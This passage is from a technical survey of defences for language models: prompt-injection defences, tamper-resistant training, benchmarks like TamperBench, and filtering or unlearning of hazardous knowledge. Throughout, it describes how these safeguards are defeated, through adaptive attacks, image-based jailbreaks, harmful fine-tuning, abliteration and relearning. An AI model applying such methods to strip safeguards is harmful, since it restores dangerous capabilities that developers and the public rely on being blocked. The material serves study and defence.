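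The researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, used different benchmarks and did not limit computation. Their results show that the original claims were wrong but cannot be used to rank the defences. A broken defence can still make attacks less likely to succeed. In one competition task, MELON cut the share of successful attempts on a version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, although at least one participant still succeeded in every task. A service that bans users after a few failed attempts could benefit from such a reduction.

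Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have failed against such defences in most of the chosen tasks, because injected text cannot alter an existing plan. However, an assistant that plans this way can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

### The defense trilemma

Some researchers have asked whether a perfect defence of the prompt is possible at all. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence D that rewrites each prompt x before the model receives it. A function f measures how harmful the model's response would be, and a prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. They prove that D cannot have all three of these properties:

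- It is continuous, so similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. The proof is short:

1. The safe prompts have an edge, where f equals τ. The edge itself is not safe, because safety requires f to be strictly below τ.
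2. Some point z on the edge has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, and D leaves all of them unchanged.
3. Since D is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too. Then f(D(z)) = τ, so D has not made z safe.

A computer has checked the proof, but the failure it establishes can be harmless. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, harm is f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. The defence D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous and changes no safe prompt. It leaves no prompt above the threshold, and fails the third condition only because some end up exactly at it. As Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, this failure is harmless if a response at the threshold is a polite refusal.

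A second theorem gives conditions under which some prompts stay strictly above the threshold. It rests on the bound

f(D(x)) ≥ f(x) − ℓ(K + 1) · d(x, z)

Here d is distance, K is the largest factor by which D can stretch distances, and ℓ is the most that harm can change per unit of distance when the defence moves a prompt. If harm rises from z with a slope steeper than ℓ(K + 1), the defence cannot reduce it fast enough. In the example above, the slope is 1 and ℓ(K + 1) is 2, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem applies mainly when the defence moves prompts in directions that hardly affect harm, which a competent designer would try to avoid.

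The experiments do not remove this doubt. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of 82 cells, each representing a kind of prompt, and 66 of the cells were unsafe. Their first test used a "defence" that changes nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe. Another test used a smooth defence that moves prompts at 89.5° to the direction that reduces harm fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and these were among the 68 that did. When they instead allowed the defence to jump as many as eight grid steps, no unsafe cells remained.

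Real defences also violate the assumptions, because prompts are separate strings and so do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite set of observations, but the problematic boundary point need not correspond to any prompt someone could type. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must map at least two different prompts to the same one. A filter that replaces every harmful prompt with the same refusal message does this without losing anything the defender wanted to keep.

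Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude output checks, changes to the model's training and filters that reject prompts, so their theorem does not cover the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Those filters failed because they misjudged which prompts were dangerous, a problem the theorem avoids by treating f as given.

### Attacks through image inputs

Many language models now accept pictures, which exposes them to the continuous attacks used against image classifiers. An attacker with the weights can run PGD on the pixels until the picture makes the model comply with a harmful request. Unlike changed embeddings, the resulting picture is an ordinary input that anyone can upload to a hosted service. A picture also gives the attacker far more values to adjust than a short string of tokens.

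Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against such an attack on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open model that accepts text and images. They used 133 harmful requests and allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels per pixel, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Circuit breakers reduced compliance by 84% compared with the original model. Prompting the model to avoid harmful replies hardly helped. With circuit breakers, scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding stayed within 0.5% of the original model's.

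This is a large improvement under a generous budget, and it suggests that blocking harmful replies may be easier than making a model classify every image correctly. But the study used a standard attack that was not adapted to circuit breakers. The study's embedding attack had also seemed to fail until Schwinn and Geisler improved it, and both attacks follow gradients through continuous inputs. The 84% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

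Circuit breakers also protect only against replies that are harmful in themselves. If an attacker makes a model that reads road signs mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the reply contains nothing harmful for circuit breakers to interrupt. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not defend against such attacks.

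## Training safeguards to survive changes to the weights

In Che and colleagues' experiments, circuit breakers stopped almost every prompt attack from extracting hazardous knowledge, but a little further training brought that knowledge back. Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive training by an attacker.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, define success by what the attack costs. Let g measure how harmful a model is, and let φ be the highest level the developer will accept. The developer looks for weights θ that maximize

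t(θ) = the smallest t for which g(θₜ) > φ

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps of harmful training. The defence works if t(θ) is more than the attacker can afford in time or computing power. Rosati and colleagues add three conditions. The model must stay useful, it must resist harmful data that the developer did not use in building the defence, and other people must still be able to train it for harmless tasks.

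### Simulating the attacker

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, write its objective as

min over θ of λ_TR · 𝔼 [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights that a simulated attacker obtains by fine-tuning the model, and L_TR is large if the attacked model is still dangerous. L_retain combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

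1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this step pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random vectors.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Compute the gradient of L_TR on the attacked copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other simulated attacks and average the gradients.
5. Add the gradient of L_retain, update the original weights and return to step 2.

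To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 such updates. An exact gradient would have to account for how every original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moves a weight from 0.2 to 0.5, TAR computes the gradient at 0.5 and applies it at 0.2.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. On hazardous text, TAR rewards the attacked model for high entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is greatest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token. This eventually stopped the simulated attacker at every step. Maximizing the attacker's own loss on that text failed because the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, after which it fell again. For refusals, L_TR rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful reply.

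Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on tests of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU without the related subjects.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | Best other method after attacks | MMLU, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
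| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2, 60.7 |

TAR restricted hazardous knowledge far better than the other methods did, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

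### Turning harmful representations into noise

Representation noising (RepNoise) does not simulate an attack. It tries to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on, using the loss

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful text, and the minus sign means that training raises it. The remaining term compares the model's activations Z on a harmful text X with random noise:

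ℓ_noise = KL( p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) )

Rosati and colleagues include the noise term because a model can become bad at writing harmful text while its inner layers still represent that text in detail. Further training could then quickly reconnect those layers to the output. If the activations were pure noise, later layers could not recover any information about the text from them. Since the KL divergence is hard to estimate from a sample of activations, RepNoise replaces it with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is near zero when both come from the same distribution. It applies this penalty layer by layer.

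The experiments supported this reasoning. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers in six settings, and a classifier rated the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 afterwards. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, it rose to between 0.26 and 0.77. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection.

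### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, which Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang proposed in 2025, lets the attacker train the model but tries to ensure that the training ruins it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give a loss equivalent to

L = cos(g_h, g_b) − ln CE(y⁻) + λ · CE(y⁺)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y⁻ stands for harmful replies and y⁺ for refusals. g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful replies, and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary text.

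The first term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful replies, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

−η · ‖g_h‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_h, g_b)

Suppose η is 0.1 and both gradients have length 2. If their cosine is 0.5, the harmful step lowers the loss on ordinary text by 0.2, so the model improves at both tasks, but if the cosine is −0.5, the step raises that loss by 0.2.

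The second term makes harmful replies less likely. Its gradient is −g_h divided by the loss, so for the same g_h it is one-fifth as large at a loss of 10 as at a loss of 2. This keeps the term from dominating training. The third term trains the model to refuse.

The formula for the change in loss holds only for small steps. As fine-tuning moves the weights further from their released values, the two gradients may stop opposing each other, and harmful training would then no longer damage the model.

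### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the published RepNoise and TAR models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and the models did much worse than in their original tests. The retests used only fine-tuning, the one kind of tampering that the two defences were claimed to resist.

The original RepNoise test always presented the training data in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at two of the three training strengths, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. A different implementation of the same training broke the defence more consistently.

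TAR failed in a similar way. Its developers had reported scores for three of the original attacks on biology knowledge, two near chance and one about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and each attack's best run scored over 60%, close to the original Llama model's score. A small change to the training schedule made the attacks succeed more reliably.

An early version of TAR also kept more knowledge than its developers' test detected. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual conversation format and had GPT-4o or people read the answers, the biology score rose from about 25% to more than 45%, without any change to the weights. A second version fixed this weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

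Neither method seems to remove the information it targets. Qi and colleagues largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers by fine-tuning it on only 100 harmless examples, chosen because such data tends to weaken safeguards. TAR's biology score largely recovered after the model was trained on the text it was supposed to remember. Neither training set contained the hazardous material, so the models must have kept much of it.

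TAR's protection apparently came in part from numerical instability. In the attacks that failed, the first gradients were so large that the attacker's updates probably damaged the model, and the loss rose sharply. When Qi and colleagues avoided this instability, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge returned. Gradient masking has a similar effect in image classifiers.

Averaging scores across attacks had made these failures harder to see. In the version of TAR's biology test that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same dataset with different settings. If 27 attacks leave a score at 25% and one raises it to 65%, the average is 26.4%, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

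Kuo and colleagues later compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 76.6% on the undefended model, 75.8% with RepNoise and 73.4% with SEAM. TAR reduced the rate to 50.4%, which is much less protection than its developers' results had suggested.

### How many steps a safeguard resists

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper claims only "hundreds of steps".

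Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps. *TamperBench* repeats this comparison but gives both figures in steps. Some of the apparent gap may come from the difference in units, because each step normally uses a batch of examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples last for only about 313 steps. TAR's claim was already in steps, however, and the attacks that Qi and colleagues used to break it ran for 1,000 steps.

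The number of steps may also explain why TAR did well in Che and colleagues' tests, where no fine-tuning attack used more than 16 updates. A safeguard can hold for 16 updates and fail before 1,000, so a claim of tamper resistance means little without a stated limit on the attacker's training.

### TamperBench

The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is an incomplete measure of its robustness, because the attacker can also change the data and the training settings. *TamperBench* therefore searches for the most damaging settings for each model. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training.

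The researchers tested each model against nine attacks: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, and one attack on the model's internal representations. They ran 40 search trials for each model and attack pair, or 7,560 in all. A language model graded the attacked models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the replies complied and how specific and convincing they were.

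A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, an attack can appear successful after ruining the model. When the researchers ignored the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B from one type of fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The limit is rather imprecise because they used a sample of 560 questions. At that sample size, a score of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the limit allows it to fall by only 0.045.

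For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One attack was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who tested only that attack would have underestimated the risk for the other seven. A smaller test gave no evidence that larger models are more resistant. One kind of harmful fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

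TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 0.24. Because the harmfulness score partly reflects the quality of the answers, some of TAR's improvement may come from a general loss of ability, which a developer could also get by releasing a weaker model.

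TAR did better under a second grading model, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The size of its benefit depends considerably on the grader, but the attacks remained effective under both.

The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three base models, using their developers' recommended settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of them left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. One of these was Booster, which aims to weaken the effect of harmful training. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1, while average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more.

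Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After tuning, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers searched for new attack settings after tuning the defences, so the defences were not merely fitted to one fixed attack. Against full-strength fine-tuning, however, every combination still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

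### When a higher cost is worth having

Few defenders expect to make tampering impossible. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model with accessible weights needs a mechanism in those weights that makes harmful adaptation more expensive. The value of such a mechanism depends on the attacker's budget, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

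The attacker also has to pay only once. If removing a safeguard costs $50 and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cost is half a cent per person. Raising the cost to $500 would hardly help, because one determined hobbyist could still pay it. The cost is a real barrier only if it is more than anyone willing to share the altered model can afford. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will use a large fraction of the computation used in pretraining, so under their assumption a defence only has to withstand attacks that use less than that.

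Besides computation, an attacker may need suitable data and some expertise, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting the data is a serious obstacle. They also note that some researchers measure attacks by steps and others by tokens, computation or effort, which makes it hard to compare claims about what an attack requires.

Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders make limited claims, like those used to rate safes. A TL-15 rating, for instance, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the buyer knows what to expect. Those 15 minutes can save the safe's contents because an alarm may bring a guard in that time. But nobody is watching an attack on a private copy of a model, so the attacker can continue for as long as necessary.

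Delaying an attack is more useful when the developer keeps control of the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can limit the number of steps and screen out most harmful data. Under those conditions, a defence that withstands 64 steps of fine-tuning on data that is 2% harmful could be quite useful.

Safeguards that fail against a determined attacker may still prevent accidents, which Qi and colleagues regard as progress in itself. In *TamperBench*, one model defended with a method called CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The two models had the same average under malicious attacks.

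### Preparing for more than fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues found that defences built against fine-tuning can fail when an attacker changes the model in other ways. Their remedy is abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration means editing a model to remove the direction in its activations that controls refusal. Like TAR, ART simulates the attack during training. It makes the edit on a copy of the model, choosing the layer where the edit does most to make harmful replies likelier, and then uses the loss

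L = −γ₁ · ln( CE(θ̃; y⁻) + ε ) + γ₂ · CE(θ; y⁺)

θ̃ stands for the edited weights and θ for the original ones. The first term makes harmful replies y⁻ less likely from the edited model, with ε as a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The second preserves the replies y⁺ that the developer wants to keep. ART applies the gradient from the edited copy directly to the original weights, the same shortcut that TAR uses.

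Kuo and colleagues report an overall reduction in attack success of 10 to 20%, though individual results vary more. On Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, ART cut the success of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, ART also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding it to TAR reduced these refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

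ART by itself did not protect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against fine-tuning, which had a success rate of 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0% and that of abliteration from 83% to 67%.

Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of tampering, or applying these methods for longer and perhaps during pretraining. They acknowledge that training after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge, in which case developers would have to filter that knowledge out of the pretraining data.

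## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of language models

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so an attacker can recover it by removing the refusals with a little fine-tuning. If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to know enough about the subject to find suitable material and train the model on it.

This obstacle exists only if the knowledge is really absent from the weights. Developers can try to ensure this by leaving the relevant text out of the training data or by making the model unlearn the knowledge after training.

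### The filter in "Deep Ignorance"

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The filter targeted facts that relate to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves, such as which mutations appear when a flu virus spreads between mammals.

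1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology with dangerous uses. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the web pages.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, rated each flagged document, and the researchers discarded those that scored above a low threshold.

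Another, simpler filter discarded every flagged document without using the classifier. Even applying all three steps to all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues had used, but found that models could score well on it without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, and three language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868.

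They also ran a version of the test that did not show the model the alternatives. For each possible answer a to a question q, they computed the average log-probability of its n tokens:

score(a) = (1/n) Σₜ ln p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counted as the model's choice. The table gives results in percent. Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

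| Filter on web pages | Filter on final data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no alternatives shown | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

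Without seeing the answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because test-taking tricks still worked on some questions. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mainly from one reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

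### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about biology with dangerous uses, including papers that the test questions came from. The attack required full access to the weights and used 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted it, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

The filtered models were also the most resistant in every other tampering test except one, which changed the models' internal activations. This attack raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but it did not work when the model could not see the answer choices. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to the attack.

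The fine-tuning attack took little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be the greater obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But an attacker could use existing papers, if they can find them, instead of writing new ones.

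### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

After unlearning, a model can fail a test either because the knowledge is gone or because the model can no longer use knowledge it still has. Relearning tests try to distinguish these cases. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 100 unrelated facts, and an evaluator then retrains it on 50 of them. If the model also starts correctly answering questions about the other 50, that knowledge must have survived in its weights, because the retraining data didn't contain it.

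*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) introduced datasets for measuring hidden knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, its attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy against every method tested that had preserved the model's other abilities. The methods tested included training on incorrect facts and RMU, which pushes activations on the unwanted text towards a random vector.

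Ordinary training can accidentally restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn a set of news articles and then trained it on general instructions to restore its ability to answer questions. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, although the new data was unlikely to contain the articles. Its score for reproducing the articles word for word rose only from 12.3 to 14.3.

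"Deep Ignorance" compares data filtering with circuit breakers more directly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology tests. The protection from circuit breakers quickly disappeared, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, so the circuit breakers had hidden knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

One explanation is that unlearning mainly changes how a model retrieves information. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that unlearning alters what the model extracts about the topic in its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some supposedly unlearned knowledge by changing only the prompt.

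*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied the weights of networks trained on logical clauses. After erasing one clause, the researchers fine-tuned the network on others. Nearly all of the resulting change in the weights was parallel to the change made by the erasure. Random drift would have moved the weights in many other directions too, so this suggests that the new training reversed the erasure.

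### Filtering individual tokens

Discarding whole documents can remove a lot of useful text because of a few dangerous passages, and a model can still learn from a short passage in an otherwise harmless document. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. One version of their method lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. A stricter version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

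The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the stricter method, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. Both types of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance.

The factor of 7,000 measures how much filtering slows learning during pretraining, but attackers can undo the effect with far less training. To match the unfiltered model's predictions of medical text, they needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens against the stricter method as against RMU, and only 1.5 times as many against document filtering.

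This last figure looks much worse than the results in "Deep Ignorance". One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specialised questions. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning many facts. The models and subjects also differed, so the studies do not give a single figure for how durable filtering is.

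### Training against the unwanted text

Filtering gives a model no direct training on how to respond to the forbidden subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add such training by using some of the discarded documents as negative examples. In simplified form, the two updates are

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; permitted text)

θ ← θ + cη ∇L(θ; medical text)

η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. The first update lowers the loss on permitted text as usual. After every 50 such steps, the second update raises the loss on medical text.

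For models with about 1 billion parameters, the table shows how many medical tokens an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, and how much each method raised the loss on a biology test before the attack.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
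| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

With suppression, the attack on the largest models took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, compared with three times as many in the smallest models. That is still only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting and do not claim that the trend will continue in larger models.

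Teaching false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the altered versions to the final training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

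### Distillation and removable weights

Distillation can remove knowledge that stays hidden in a model after unlearning. The developer trains a new model, starting from random weights, to match the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary text. Knowledge that the old model no longer expresses is unlikely to reach the new one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that these new models relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. Training an existing model to imitate one without the ability did not have this effect, which suggests that starting from random weights is essential.

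This method does not require labels for all the pretraining data, but the developer has to train a second model. The result also depends on how well the original unlearning separated wanted from unwanted abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that the experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation, but its teacher avoids a topic because of instructions in its prompt. The resulting model kept avoiding questions about Harry Potter when a user told it to ignore earlier instructions. This shows that the avoidance no longer depends on the teacher's prompt, but not that it would survive retraining.

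Another approach stores dangerous knowledge in weights that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), examples labelled as dangerous update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer erases after training. An attacker who downloads the released model doesn't get the erased weights, but the developer can keep the complete version for trusted users.

This method can also compensate for labelling errors. In a test that removed one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, unlabelled examples of the unwanted language still mostly changed the reserved weights. A filter that missed those examples would have left them in the ordinary training data. However, deleting the reserved weights doesn't remove any knowledge the model has stored in other weights.

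### Knowledge from outside the training data

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about papers on biology with dangerous uses, and the filtered models did well when given the abstracts that contained the answers. Circuit breakers prevented this at first, but no defence worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

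If the information is easy to find, the user could read it directly, so the model may add little. The danger is greater when the model can find and combine sources the user would not understand. Casper and colleagues suggest that lack of knowledge could make a model worse at searching, as it does for people, but they know of no direct test of this in large models. On a hosted service, the provider could let only trusted users connect the model to a library of sensitive papers.

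A model might also work out dangerous facts from permitted science. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine clues from separate training documents, and they consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The "Deep Ignorance" tests don't settle this, because they mostly measure factual knowledge and the models were not separately trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

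### Filter errors and lost uses

In a test that included web pages, the list of terms in "Deep Ignorance" caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher in the training data, where relevant documents are rarer. The classifier rated only 0.94% of all the web pages as more likely than not to be relevant, while the terms flagged 8.42%. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the pages that the terms-only filter removed were harmless.

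Some of these pages would have been useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, since the terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". General tests may not detect such losses. Casper and colleagues say it is also unclear whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive cybersecurity. Filters also have to work in many languages, but the web pages in "Deep Ignorance" were in English.

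### Behaviour that does not depend on facts

A model needs little specialised knowledge to insult someone or to try to comply with a harmful request. In 2025, Maini et al. and Li et al. found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models more vulnerable to certain prompts. O'Brien et al. tested some of Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently protect them against fine-tuning either. They suggest that models may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data and are easier to leave out.

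Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After refusal training, the model trained with their stricter method refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Even the better model may be hard to control precisely, because the filtered models had trouble distinguishing branches of medicine.

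### Use by leading developers

The controlled experiments described here used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size. To test filtering the same way on a frontier model, a developer would have to train it twice, once with the filter and once without.

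According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories use basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering harmful content did not say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. OpenAI filtered hazardous documents out of the training data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite the company's own study as evidence that this filtering was ineffective, and they think the details of a filter may determine whether it works.

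Some developers' filters target material unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable material, and defers filters for specific harms until future training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, particularly those that depend on broad areas of knowledge, but warns that it is costly, makes errors and can damage a dataset.

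Developers of biological models have excluded more specific data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that findings about text may not apply to such models. It therefore trains protein models of several sizes on filtered data to measure how much computation an attacker needs to restore the missing ability.

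## Protecting image generators whose weights are public

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture. During training, the developer adds noise ε to a picture, and the network tries to predict that noise from the noisy version x_t and the caption c. The loss is

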